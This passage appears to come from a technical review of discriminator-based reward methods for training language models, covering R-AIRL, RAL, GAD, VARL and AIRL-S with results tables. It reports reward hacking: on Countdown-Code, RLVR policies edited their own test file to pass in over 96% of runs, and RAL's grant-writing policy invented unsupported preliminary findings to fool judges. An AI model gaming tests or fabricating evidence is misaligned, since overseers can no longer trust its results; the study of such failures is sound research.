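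The full table has no row for the untrained policies, so it's hard to know how much they learned from any of these rewards. As a rough guide, Lai and colleagues list 79.6% on GSM8K for the slightly older Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If Llama-3.1-8B started anywhere near that, training with the sparse reward left its accuracy about the same (80.6%), and training with the interval and dense rewards made it much worse. However, R-AIRL's policies sampled their answers at a high temperature, which tends to lower accuracy. Fanconi and colleagues also picked checkpoints by their accuracy on validation questions, so correctness influenced the final results even though it wasn't the reward.

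The early version of the work centred on the dense reward and used it to train every policy. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B reached 71% and Llama-3.1-8B reached 49%. In the revised experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scores 38.4%, about 33 points lower, and Llama-3.1-8B scores 64.6%, about 16 points higher. The labelling changed between the two versions, and other settings may have too.

A medical result changed even more. The MedReason score for Qwen2.5-7B with the sparse reward rose from 25.2% in an intermediate version to 67.1% in the revision, and the researchers blamed the lower figure on a failed training run. Every other medical score also rose, including the one for the true outcome reward, so replacing the failed run can't fully explain the changes. The published confidence intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they don't include this variation. Repeating the training could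 easily reverse a difference of three or four points between two rewards.

### Choosing among 16 samples

The trained discriminator can also rerank 16 sampled traces by their average reward. This takes far less compute than RARO's tournament, because a token classifier scores a trace in one pass.

Reranking beat a random pick from the 16 samples in 17 of the 18 settings on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. With MedReason included, it did so in 26 of 27 settings in the revised results and 23 of 27 in the earlier ones. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the weakest policy on GSM8K, the Qwen2.5-7B model that the dense reward had brought down to 38.4%. Reranking raised it to 55.7%, still 30 points below a single sample from the policy trained on the sparse reward. Policies that were already good gained less. The three trained on GSM8K with the sparse reward improved by 1.5 to 3.0 points.

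The discriminator from the failed run rescued surprisingly many answers. On GSM8K, it ranked a random correct trace above a random wrong one 71.4% of the time, slightly more often than the sparse discriminator did (69.9%). But its probabilities differed from the true share of correct traces by 45.2 points on average, against 8.3 for the sparse version. A discriminator can evidently rank finished traces reasonably well and still have trained a poor policy, possibly because it learned to rank them only after the policy had deteriorated.

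Fanconi and colleagues also compared the learned reward with a majority vote, the control missing from RARO's published results. They sampled the candidates from SFT-only models to keep them independent of the reward. The table shows the gain in percentage points over a single sample, using 16 samples and the sparse reward. The weighted vote uses the learned reward to weight each sample's vote.

| Dataset | Policy after SFT | One sample (%) | Majority vote | Learned reward | Weighted vote |
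|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | +15.6 | +11.3 | +16.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | +4.6 | +3.7 | +5.2 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | +8.7 | +10.3 | +10.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | +7.5 | +7.0 | +8.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | +7.6 | −0.2 | +8.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | +7.7 | +8.7 | +9.3 |

The plain vote beat choosing by the learned reward in four of these six rows, and in 13 of 18 when the interval and dense rewards are included. The weighted vote usually did best, but it never beat the plain vote by more than 2.2 points. Choosing the trace with the highest likelihood did worse than the plain vote everywhere.

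The learned reward is more useful when samples are scarce. A majority vote over two samples can't break a disagreement, and it gained at most 0.3 points on GSM8K. Reranking the same two samples with the learned reward gained between 2.3 and 6.4 points. The reward would also work better than voting where answers are too varied to count, though all three datasets have answers that can be matched, so they don't test this.

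### Moving a reward to another task

A learned reward that captures something general about sound reasoning should also work on other types of questions. To test this, Fanconi and colleagues took 16 samples per question from Qwen2.5-7B after SFT. They reranked the samples with interval rewards trained on each dataset alongside two other policies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Each reward therefore scored a model it hadn't been trained with, and in two-thirds of cases it was also applied to a dataset it hadn't been trained on.

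Accuracy rose in 16 of 18 combinations. It fell by 2.8 and 0.2 points in the other two, both of which used the Qwen3 reward trained on medical questions. The table shows the gain over a random pick and omits the medical data, which changed between versions.

| Reward trained on | Reward trained with | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | +12.1 | +3.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | +11.3 | +4.4 |
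| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | +13.0 | +9.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | +8.8 | +2.0 |

Changing task hurt the rewards' performance surprisingly little, and in one case improved it. The Qwen3 reward trained on school mathematics ranked MMLU-Pro answers much better than the one trained on MMLU-Pro itself. Arithmetic skill can't explain much of that, since many MMLU-Pro subjects involve no calculation. The rewards may reflect general signs of a trace going wrong, such as contradictions or an abandoned line of thought. They may equally reflect signs of a well-formatted answer, which would also carry over between datasets.

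For comparison, a majority vote over 16 samples from the same SFT model gained 15.6 points on GSM8K, more than any of the four rewards, and 7.5 points on MMLU-Pro, where only the Qwen3 reward trained on GSM8K did better.

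## RAL: a separately trained judge as the only reward

Bou and colleagues at the AI-for-science company Edison Scientific presented RAL (Reinforced Adversarial Learning) in October 2026. It learns only from questions and expert final answers, as RARO does, and doesn't need the full expert traces or easily matched short answers that R-AIRL requires. Its judge is simpler than RARO's critic because it writes no reasoning, never receives the expert's answer alongside the policy's, and cannot declare a tie.

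### The training loop

The judge is a separate language model, so it can be much larger than the policy. It receives the question and one answer, without the chain of thought. It replies with A for an expert's reference answer or B for a model-generated one, and the reward is the probability it gives to A. Scoring an answer takes a single pass through the judge.

Each training step has four parts:

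- The policy samples 8 answers to each of 64 or 128 questions (16 answers to each of 64 titles in the grant experiment).
- A parser rejects answers in the wrong format, which never reach the judge. The judge scores the rest.
- The policy update raises the probability of answers that scored above the others for the same question, subject to a KL penalty.
- The judge trains on a mixture of reference answers and policy answers with the usual classification loss.

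If the judge learns much faster than the policy, it gives every policy answer a score near zero, and the tiny differences between those scores carry little information about which answer is better. RAL therefore skips the judge's update while a running average of its accuracy is above 90% for multiplication or 75% for the other tasks. After 20 skipped updates in a row on multiplication, or 50 on the others, RAL updates the judge anyway. In R-AIRL, the discriminator falls behind the policy instead, so it gets extra updates.

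The grant experiment, the largest of the five, adds two more stabilisers. One, a replay buffer like RARO's, fills a third of each judge batch with 512 older policy answers from the last 500 policy batches, together with their references. The other is an averaged copy of the judge, which supplies the policy's rewards while the judge itself continues to train. Each new version of the judge normally makes up only 0.5% of this copy, so an old version's influence halves about every 138 updates, and a sudden change in the judge reaches the policy gradually.

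### Surface cues as a curriculum

Bou and colleagues expect a curriculum in which surface cues lose their value as the policy copies them. This depends on the policy being able to copy each cue and the judge being able to find the next one. If the judge can't find another cue, its accuracy falls to chance and its scores go flat. The policy then stops improving, even if its answers still differ from the expert's in ways that matter.

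Multiplication shows how such a sequence could work. The product of 4,321 and 5,678 is 24,534,638. A weak judge might detect only a wrong number of digits. Once the policy gets the length right, the judge could check the last digit, which must be 8 because 1 × 8 = 8, and then the leading digits, because 4,300 × 5,700 is about 24.5 million. An error in the middle digits is much harder to catch without doing most of the calculation. A judge that can't do that much in a single pass would accept 24,531,638, and the policy would get no additional reward for correcting it.

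On a task like this, where each question has one correct answer and the expert always gives it, an ideal judge amounts to a verifier. If the policy writes the correct answer with probability p, the ideal discriminator gives that answer D = 1 / (1 + p). Wrong answers get D = 0 because the expert never writes them. A correct answer therefore always scores higher than a wrong one, though its score falls from 0.91 when the policy is right 10% of the time to 0.51 when it is right 95% of the time. The ideal judge's accuracy is 1 − p/2, which falls from 95% to about 53% over the same range, so a judge that ends training close to chance may be a sign of success.

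In the three tasks with a checkable answer, the parser and the judge's prompt leave the judge only an integer, a formula or an arithmetic expression to assess, so there is little style to exploit. These tasks therefore test whether a real judge can recognise errors well enough to replace a verifier. The two writing tasks are the better test of whether the influence of surface cues disappears.

### Three tasks with a hidden verifier

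Bou and colleagues used a verifier to measure progress on three tasks but kept it out of RAL's reward:

- Integer multiplication asks for the exact product of two four-digit numbers.
- Countdown-Code turns the Countdown puzzle into a coding task, with three or four numbers and a target that varies. The policy must write its expression into a short Python file. It also returns the file that tests the answer, so it could cheat by editing the test.
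- SMILES-to-formula gives a molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes chemical structures as lines of text, and asks for the molecular formula. Acetic acid is CC(=O)O in SMILES, and its formula is C2H4O2. The notation leaves out most hydrogen atoms, so the policy has to work out how many there are.

All the models come from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. For each task, the table compares RLVR with RAL using the smallest judge, which is the same size as the policy, and RAL using the best-performing judge. Figures are percentages on 800 held-out questions, and sizes are in billions of parameters.

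| Task | Policy size | RLVR | RAL, judge as large as the policy | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.6 | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.9 (4) |
| Countdown-Code | 1.7 | 85.8 | 71.8 | 87.8 (32) |
| SMILES-to-formula | 8 | 67.9 | 77.3 | 81.6 (32) |

With a large enough judge, RAL matched RLVR on multiplication and Countdown-Code and beat it on SMILES-to-formula. Its leads of 1.1 points (about nine questions) on multiplication and 2 points on Countdown-Code are within the sampling error of an 800-question test. Its 13.7-point lead on SMILES-to-formula is far outside that error, but SFT did better still on that task, at 94.3%.

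The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards, not the share of problems solved. A correct solution scores 1, a solution that parses but fails scores 0.2, and one that doesn't parse scores 0. If every failure parsed, an average of 87.8% would mean that the policy solved about 85% of the problems.

RAL initially trailed RLVR on the first two tasks. On multiplication, the policies trained with the two larger judges came close to RLVR after 2,000 steps and matched it after 3,000. On Countdown-Code, the policy trained with the 32-billion-parameter judge overtook RLVR by 4,000 steps. Bou and colleagues list the same training lengths for RAL and RLVR: 3,000 steps for multiplication, 10,000 for Countdown-Code and 15,000 for SMILES-to-formula.

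Judge size mattered most on Countdown-Code, where Bou and colleagues tried five sizes. The smaller judges levelled off or got worse during training, the 14-billion-parameter judge approached RLVR, and only the largest passed it. This makes sense because the judge must evaluate the expression, compare the result with the target and check that each number appears exactly once, all before it writes its single letter. RARO's critic can do this in its chain of thought. RAL makes up for the missing reasoning with a judge about 19 times as large as the policy. The judge is not needed after training, but during training it uses far more compute than a verifier that checks a line of arithmetic.

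The claim that RAL learns from reference answers alone needs some qualification. GPT-5.5 wrote the Countdown-Code references, and Bou and colleagues kept only those that passed a program's checks, so a verifier filtered the data even though it never supplied a reward. The judge's prompt for this task also includes the rules of a valid solution, and the multiplication prompt describes the reference as the exact product. A capable judge could use these instructions to grade answers before learning anything from the examples. The SMILES prompt contains no such hint, so that result is the best test of the claim among the three tasks.

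The input to the Countdown-Code judge also records whether the policy modified the test file. Bou and colleagues saw little cheating of this kind, but their set-up made it easy for the judge to catch, because no reference modifies the test.

### Why a graded reward can beat a binary one

Bou and colleagues suggest that RAL overtook RLVR on SMILES-to-formula because the judge's reward is graded. RLVR learns nothing from a question when all eight answers in the sampled group are wrong. A policy with a 10% chance of answering correctly gets all eight wrong 43% of the time, and one with a 1% chance does so 92% of the time. The policy's accuracy started lower on this task than on the other two, so all-wrong groups were probably common. The judge still ranks the wrong answers, and Bou and colleagues found non-zero advantages in substantially more groups under RAL.

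*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) confirms the problem. It logged 800 groups of four answers while a 9-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K, and found that 69% of the groups were all right or all wrong. Its remedy keeps the verifier but gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. RLVR with this change would be a stronger baseline for RAL than standard RLVR.

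A graded reward also has a cost. Suppose the policy gives four wrong formulas for acetic acid, with these invented scores:

| Answer | Judge's score | Score minus group mean |
|---|---|---|
| C2H3O2 | 0.30 | +0.15 |
| C2H6O2 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C3H6O2 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| C2H8O | 0.05 | −0.10 |

Training would make the wrong answer C2H3O2 more likely. *CoRPO* (2025) identifies this as a general flaw in GRPO with graded rewards, because a failed answer gets a positive advantage whenever it scores above its group's average. It describes the problem as common early in training and on hard tasks. On SMILES-to-formula, the flaw may be harmless or even useful. A policy that is one hydrogen short has counted almost everything correctly, and the reasoning behind its answer probably needs only a small correction. But in a proof or code, an answer that looks nearly right may rest on a completely different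 approach from the one that works.

Results from one baseline suggest that the graded reward isn't the whole explanation for RAL's advantage over RLVR. Bou and colleagues also trained a policy on the judge's score multiplied by the verifier's result, so wrong answers earned zero reward and groups with no correct answers gave no signal, as in RLVR. This policy still reached 77.6% on SMILES-to-formula, 9.7 points above RLVR and level with RAL using the 8-billion-parameter judge. Feedback on all-wrong groups can't account for that gain, which could come from chance differences between training runs or from the way the judge's score varies between questions. An ideal judge gives a correct answer up to twice as much reward on a question the policy rarely solves as on one it always solves, so training would concentrate on the harder questions.

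### A frozen judge and a co-trained one

For tasks without a verifier, a simpler approach is to use an existing model as the judge without further training. Bou and colleagues compared this with RAL on writing scientific abstracts. The references were 5,000 published abstracts from medicine and biomedicine, most from 2024 to 2026. The 8-billion-parameter policy always received the same instruction, to write a scientifically plausible research abstract, with no title and no mention of medicine. To match the references, it had to learn from the reward alone that they were all biomedical.

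The frozen judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Bou and colleagues gave it two advantages over RAL's judge. Its input included a real abstract next to the generated one, and its prompt stated that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical. The policy received a reward of 1 when Haiku classified the generated abstract as the real one and 0 otherwise.

The policy's reward rose steadily, but its abstracts became more and more alike. By the end, 125 of 128 were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. Their wording varied, and they were full of plausible doses, test statistics and p-values, but their subject was environmental toxicology, outside the biomedical field Haiku had been told to expect.

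RAL's judge, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, got its information about the field only from the references. Under RAL, the share of biomedical abstracts rose to nearly 100%. The variety of the abstracts, measured by the distance between their embeddings, fell at first and then returned to about its starting level.

A co-trained judge resists this kind of collapse because its ideal score depends on the density ratio. If 98% of the policy's abstracts are about oysters and microplastics but only 0.1% of the references are, the ideal discriminator would give an oyster abstract a score of 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.98), or about 0.001. Repeating a theme makes it a sign of the policy's work, so the reward for it disappears. Haiku was never shown more than two abstracts at a time and was never updated, so it could not detect the repeated theme.

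However, the experiment changed several things at once. The two judges were different models, one compared pairs while the other scored single abstracts, and one gave a binary reward while the other gave a probability. A Qwen3 judge trained on the references and then frozen would have isolated the effect of continued training. *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026) does provide some evidence that continued training helps. It reports that critics trained alongside the policy worked better than fixed critics on free-form text and code, although its method also relies on an outside validator.

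### Grant abstracts that pass for real ones

The hardest test was to write a grant proposal's abstract from its title alone. The reference abstracts came from the public grant database of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Bou and colleagues trained on about 20,000 title-abstract pairs from the 2026 fiscal year and held out 128 for testing. The policy had 32 billion parameters, and the judge was Qwen3-235B, the largest Qwen3 model.

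Evaluators saw a title with two abstracts, one real and one generated, and had to pick the generated one. The fooling rate is the share of comparisons in which they picked the real abstract, so an evaluator who guesses at random has a fooling rate of 50%. The human evaluators all had a biomedical PhD or were working towards one. The five model judges were recent systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none had supplied rewards during training.

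| Author of the abstract | Fooling rate, people | Fooling rate, model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Policy after RAL | 55% | about 35% |
| Same model before RAL | 44% | at most 4% |
| Frontier models | 21–37% | at most 4% |

The untrained model already fooled people 44% of the time, so RAL needed only a small improvement to reach chance, which makes the human result less impressive. People often do poorly at this task even when the model wasn't trained to deceive them. In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists recognised abstracts written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash from ordinary prompts as AI-written only 49.3% of the time. They judged one abstract at a time, though, and side-by-side comparison may be easier, since people in the NIH test identified the frontier models' abstracts in most cases.

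The change in the model judges' error rate is stronger evidence. They almost never mistook a real abstract for a generated one when the generated one came from the untrained policy, a frontier model or a policy trained with SFT. After RAL they did so about a third of the time, still short of the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference. Bou and colleagues think the model judges may pick up subtle cues that people miss, but they didn't test this. The error rate also dropped and recovered repeatedly during training.

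Some of the references may be partly machine-written. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examined confidential proposals from two large American universities for 2023 to 2025. At the NIH, proposals with high language-model involvement were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding than those with low involvement, even when they came from the same investigators. The database lists funded projects, so it probably contains a good deal of text written with a language model. Where it does, the policy is learning to imitate researchers working with a language model, and evaluators can less clearly separate human from machine writing.

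The training curves fit the curriculum hypothesis. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on replayed ones stayed high. Bou and colleagues interpret this as the policy finding a feature that briefly misleads the judge, which then learns to discount it even though the policy keeps using it. They also read a sample of the outputs and found that later abstracts had more coherent arguments, with aims that tested a stated hypothesis and experiments that addressed alternative explanations. The reasoning traces also became more specific, although the judge never received them.

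However, the same curves would appear if the policy and the judge were moving from one superficial trick to another, so they show that the features kept changing but not that they became deeper. The evidence for depth is the researchers' own reading of a small sample.

### Convincing proposals and sound ones

Two sample abstracts fooled all five model judges and most of the human evaluators. One proposes a treatment for acute kidney injury and reports that, in preliminary mouse studies, it was more effective than the most advanced drug in development. The other, on ageing blood stem cells, reports that the applicants had discovered a gene essential to young cells. The policy had seen only a title and had no data to support either finding.

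The training objective encourages these claims. Real grant abstracts often cite preliminary results because reviewers want evidence that a project is feasible. An abstract without them looks less like a reference and gets a lower reward. The judge receives only the title and abstract, so it can't distinguish real findings from invented ones, and neither could the evaluators. The kidney proposal also never names the antioxidants in its treatment, while the real abstract with the same title specifies a compound of tellurium and caffeic acid.

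Every reference is a funded proposal, and the policy wrote every negative example. The data include no rejected human proposals, so the judge isn't trained to tell a strong proposal from a weak one by a competent scientist. The data also omit the outcomes of the funded projects.

Human reviewers also struggle to judge ideas on paper. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea for a language-processing project. Experts wrote some of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others. Before the work began, reviewers rated the model's ideas higher for expected effectiveness, at 6.0 out of 10 against 4.8 for the experts' ideas. Afterward, the model's ideas scored 4.1 and the experts' still scored 4.8. With only 43 projects, the final difference isn't statistically significant,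 but the model's scores did fall significantly more than the experts'.

The pattern has persisted since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In blind reviews for *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI-written research proposals scored 20 points lower than real 2026 papers on expected success but only 4 points lower on presentation. RAL's judge scores the written abstract, so it is best placed to close the presentation gap, which is the smaller of the two.

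Bou and colleagues propose giving the policy and the judge the same real experimental results, so that the judge could penalise claims the data don't support. The judge would still have no direct way to learn whether the proposed experiments would work.

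## Discriminators combined with a verifier or trained on a stronger model's output

Demonstrations are cheap when the expert is a stronger language model, because researchers can query it as often as they can afford. If its developer publishes the weights, a weaker model (the student) can also learn from the probabilities the stronger one (the teacher) assigns to every token. Companies that sell access to their best models usually return only text, so distillation from these models normally means SFT on the teacher's answers, though a discriminator can also be trained with only text.

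### GAD: learning from GPT-5's text

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained students against a discriminator, a method they call generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an extra output layer that turns an answer y into a single score D(y). The score can be any real number. For the teacher's answer y_T and the student's answer y_S to the same prompt, the objective is

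max over student, min over discriminator: E[ −log σ( D(y_T) − D(y_S) ) ]

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). The discriminator lowers this loss by scoring the teacher's answer above the student's, and GRPO trains the student with D(y_S) as the reward.

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, a standard way to learn from pairwise preferences. Its ideal solution is again the density ratio. Suppose the teacher writes an answer with probability p and the student with probability q. Given one answer from each, a and b, without knowing which is which, the chance that a is the teacher's is

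p(a) · q(b) / ( p(a) · q(b) + p(b) · q(a) ) = σ( log( p(a)/q(a) ) − log( p(b)/q(b) ) )

The loss is therefore lowest when D(y) equals log( p(y)/q(y) ) plus a constant. The constant can differ between prompts, but GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. The pairwise loss worked better than the usual classification loss, probably because the discriminator doesn't have to learn an absolute scale for every prompt. The smallest student scored 48.9 on the main test with the pairwise loss and 47.9 with the classification loss.

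The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the five students were instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Training used 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In the first of three epochs, the students trained with SFT on the teacher's answers while the discriminator also trained. GPT-4o then wrote its own answer to each test prompt and rated the student's answer against it, so a score of 50 presumably means the two were equally good. The table shows scores on held-out LMSYS-Chat prompts and the average over three other instruction-following datasets.

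| Student | LMSYS, untrained | LMSYS, SFT | LMSYS, GAD | Others, untrained | Others, SFT | Others, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

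GAD beat SFT for every student on every test set. The 14-billion-parameter student finished slightly above its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, which scored 51.7 on LMSYS-Chat and 49.8 on the others. But that student was already within 1.7 points of the teacher before distillation, so this measure barely separates strong models from weak ones.

Length may explain part of the gain. On LMSYS-Chat, GAD's answers were 11% to 36% longer than the untrained student's, while SFT produced answers close to the teacher's length. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail. Human annotators also preferred GAD, choosing its answer more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time in almost every comparison, but they may have liked longer answers too. None of the tests has answers that a program can check, so the results show little about reasoning.

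Ye and colleagues also ran the control missing from RAL's comparison with Claude Haiku, in which they trained a discriminator on the student's own answers and then froze it. After about 300 steps of training against it, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. This did not happen with the co-trained discriminator. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that co-training has its own source of instability, because the reward depends on which student answers serve as negative examples. Its method keeps past answers as negatives for the discriminator, much like the replay buffers in RARO and RAL, but still trains the student only on new answers.

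### How large the discriminator should be

Findings conflict on how large the discriminator should be. Ye and colleagues got their best results when the student and discriminator were the same size. Raising the discriminator from 3 to 7 billion parameters lowered the smallest student's score from 48.9 to 47.8, and raising it from 7 to 14 billion lowered the next student's from 50.8 to 50.5.

A discriminator smaller than the generator can learn shortcuts that held-out accuracy doesn't reveal. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a critic to tell a model family's real reasoning traces from traces written by a generator. The first critic was smaller than the generator and learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It scored well on held-out pairs but gave the generator no useful training signal. Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator. The report has a single author and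 gives no figures, but the failure is plausible because a style shortcut works just as well on new pairs from the same two sources.

RAL, by contrast, gained from a judge up to 19 times as large as the policy. The difference is probably due largely to the tasks, because telling GPT-5's chat answers from a small model's takes far less capacity than checking arithmetic in one pass. On the chat task, a larger discriminator may tell the two apart too easily.

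### VARL: a correctness gate

A verifier checks whether an answer is right but not how it is written. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used demonstrations to supply the second kind of feedback. Their reward for an output y is

R = D(φ(y)) if the verifier passes y, and 0 otherwise

D is the discriminator's probability that the output came from the demonstrations. The function φ selects what the discriminator receives, such as the final code without the reasoning. Bou and colleagues used the same product as a baseline in their SMILES experiment.

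VARL gives wrong outputs no reward regardless of their discriminator score, so the only policy outputs it uses to train the discriminator are those that pass the verifier. The discriminator therefore can't rely on mistakes to tell policy outputs from demonstrations and has to learn other differences between them.

### The divergence that the reward measures

Fix a prompt and let α be the policy's pass rate. Let ρ(z) be the probability that a demonstration has features z, and π(z) the probability that one of the policy's correct outputs has them. The expected reward is

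α · Σ π(z) · D(z)

The optimal discriminator, derived earlier, is D = ρ / (ρ + π), so each term of the sum is ρπ / (ρ + π). Since (ρ + π)² − (ρ − π)² = 4ρπ, dividing both sides by 4(ρ + π) gives

ρπ / (ρ + π) = (ρ + π)/4 − (ρ − π)² / ( 4(ρ + π) )

Both distributions sum to one, so (ρ + π)/4 sums to 1/2. The expected reward is therefore

α · (2 − Δ) / 4, where Δ = Σ (ρ − π)² / (ρ + π)

Δ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they don't overlap. At a given pass rate, a higher reward means a lower divergence. Damani and colleagues define π over all the policy's outputs. With that definition, α separates out only if correctness is independent of the features. Restricting π to correct outputs makes the step exact and matches how they train the discriminator.

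Suppose programmers fix a bug with a small edit 90% of the time and a full rewrite 10%, while the policy's correct fixes are 20% edits and 80% rewrites. Then Δ is 0.99, and the policy's correct fixes earn 0.25 on average, compared with 0.5 if the policy matched the programmers.

The gate therefore doesn't always favor accuracy over style. The rewriting policy earns 0.20 with a pass rate of 80%, while a policy that matches the programmers but passes only 50% of the time earns 0.25.

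The formula also assumes that the discriminator is optimal after every change in the policy. But the discriminator stays fixed during a policy update, so the update weights each output by D, whereas the formula's exact derivative uses D². Both weights rank the outputs in the same order, so small updates should still reduce the divergence.

### Why a probability is steadier than log-odds

Many adversarial methods, including R-AIRL, use the discriminator's log-odds as the reward. Damani and colleagues compared that choice with three others on paper. With r = ρ/π, the rewards for a correct output are:

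| Reward | Formula | r = 100 | r = 1 | r = 0.01 | Divergence it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | log r | 4.6 | 0 | −4.6 | Reverse KL |
| Softplus of the log-odds | log(1 + r) | 4.6 | 0.69 | 0.01 | One-sided Jensen–Shannon |
| Square root of the odds | √r | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | Squared Hellinger |
| Probability | r / (1 + r) | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 | Vincze–Le Cam |

Log-odds have two problems when used as a reward behind a gate. The first is that they can be negative. In the example, a correct rewrite has r = 0.1/0.8 and log-odds of −2.08, while a wrong answer gets 0, so training would favour the wrong answer. The log-odds average to minus a KL divergence, so their average is never positive, and raising the pass rate lowers the expected reward.

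The second problem is that log-odds have no limit, so one output that the discriminator gives a probability near 0 or 1 can dominate its group and make the policy update noisy. The next two rewards in the table are never negative but also have no upper limit. Only the probability stays between 0 and 1.

The drawback of this stability is a weak training signal when the discriminator is confident. Outputs with r of 0.01 and 0.001 differ by 2.3 in log-odds but by only 0.009 in probability, so the policy learns little about which is better. VARL handles this much as RAL does, by updating the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest policy outputs is below 80%.

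### What the demonstrations added

Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks. The first was fixing bugs in Python programs, with 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations and unit tests as the verifier. VARL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 50% to 65%. RLVR reached about the same accuracy, so the whole gain could have come from the verifier. The demonstrations kept the edits small. VARL's edits were about as large as the programmers'. RLVR tended to rewrite programs from scratch, although the prompt told it not to.

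In one published example, a program stores the result of Python's in-place sort, which returns nothing, and uses the wrong operator for powers. SFT fixed only the operator. VARL fixed both errors and changed nothing else. RLVR replaced the whole program with a shorter one that was also wrong.

The second task was writing stories from Reddit prompts. Its "verifier" was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which compared each story with a human one, so it measured preference rather than correctness. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, with GPT-5.5 as the final judge. RLVR won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.

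For this task, VARL's discriminator received short descriptions of plot, style and tone. When it received the full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short during training.

On the third task, Countdown-Code, the demonstrations also affected correctness. The verifier ran the policy's solution against the policy's own copy of the test file, so editing the test earned full reward. RLVR learned to cheat this way. Even when it started from an SFT model with an added KL penalty, it cheated more than 96% of the time at every penalty strength. VARL cheated 1% of the time and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, a gain the flawed verifier could not have produced alone. RLVR with a sound verifier reached slightly higher accuracy.

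The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated too. If cheating were the only difference between the sources and 96% of the policy's passing outputs cheated, an ideal discriminator would score a cheating output 0.09 and an honest one 0.96. Once the policy's cheating rate fell below 10%, the ideal discriminator would give cheating outputs the higher score. The observed rate of 1% is lower than this predicts, perhaps because the real discriminator doesn't estimate such small differences accurately.

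In VARL, training on the discriminator's score alone barely improved accuracy on either coding task. RAL did much better on Countdown-Code with a judge as its only reward. One reason may be that RAL trained for longer. It ran for 10,000 steps, whereas VARL's single epoch comes to about 117 policy updates on this task.

### AIRL-S: step rewards from the model's own correct traces

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, used a verifier both as a reward and to choose the demonstrations. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B, samples several traces per question, and the ones with correct answers go into a buffer of reference traces. The method can also use traces from other sources, but in the experiments the expert traces came from the policy itself.

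The discriminator has the AIRL form, which includes the policy's probability, and scores one reasoning step at a time. The policy then trains on an equal mix of the learned step reward and a binary correctness reward.

Because the reference traces are the policy's own traces with the wrong ones removed, Bayes' theorem gives the ideal reward for a step:

log( P(correct answer | steps up to and including this one) / P(correct answer | steps before it) )

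If a step raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 80%, its reward is log 1.6 = 0.47. If it lowers the chance to 10%, the reward is log 0.2 = −1.61. The reward therefore distributes the verifier's result over the steps of the trace. It contains no outside knowledge of good reasoning, and a trace with two errors that cancel counts as a reference. The discriminator also has little opportunity to separate the two sets by style, since the same model wrote both. This is only approximately true, because the buffer keeps traces from earlier versions of the policy.

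Jin and colleagues' comparison separates the two rewards. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two sets of mathematics problems and on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

| Training signal | MATH500 | AMC | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.0 | 33.7 | 79.4 |
| Right-or-wrong reward only | 76.6 | 54.2 | 81.6 |
| Learned step reward only | 79.4 | 57.8 | 80.7 |
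| Both | 80.2 | 59.0 | 83.3 |

The right-or-wrong reward alone produced 56% of the gain on MATH500, 81% on AMC and 56% on MBPP. Adding the step reward solved only 18, 4 and 7 more problems, respectively, so only the MATH500 gain is much evidence that it helps. Across all eight benchmarks in the main results, AIRL-S raised the average from 48.9% to 57.5%. AMC contributed more than a third of that rise, and most of the AMC gain did not require a discriminator.

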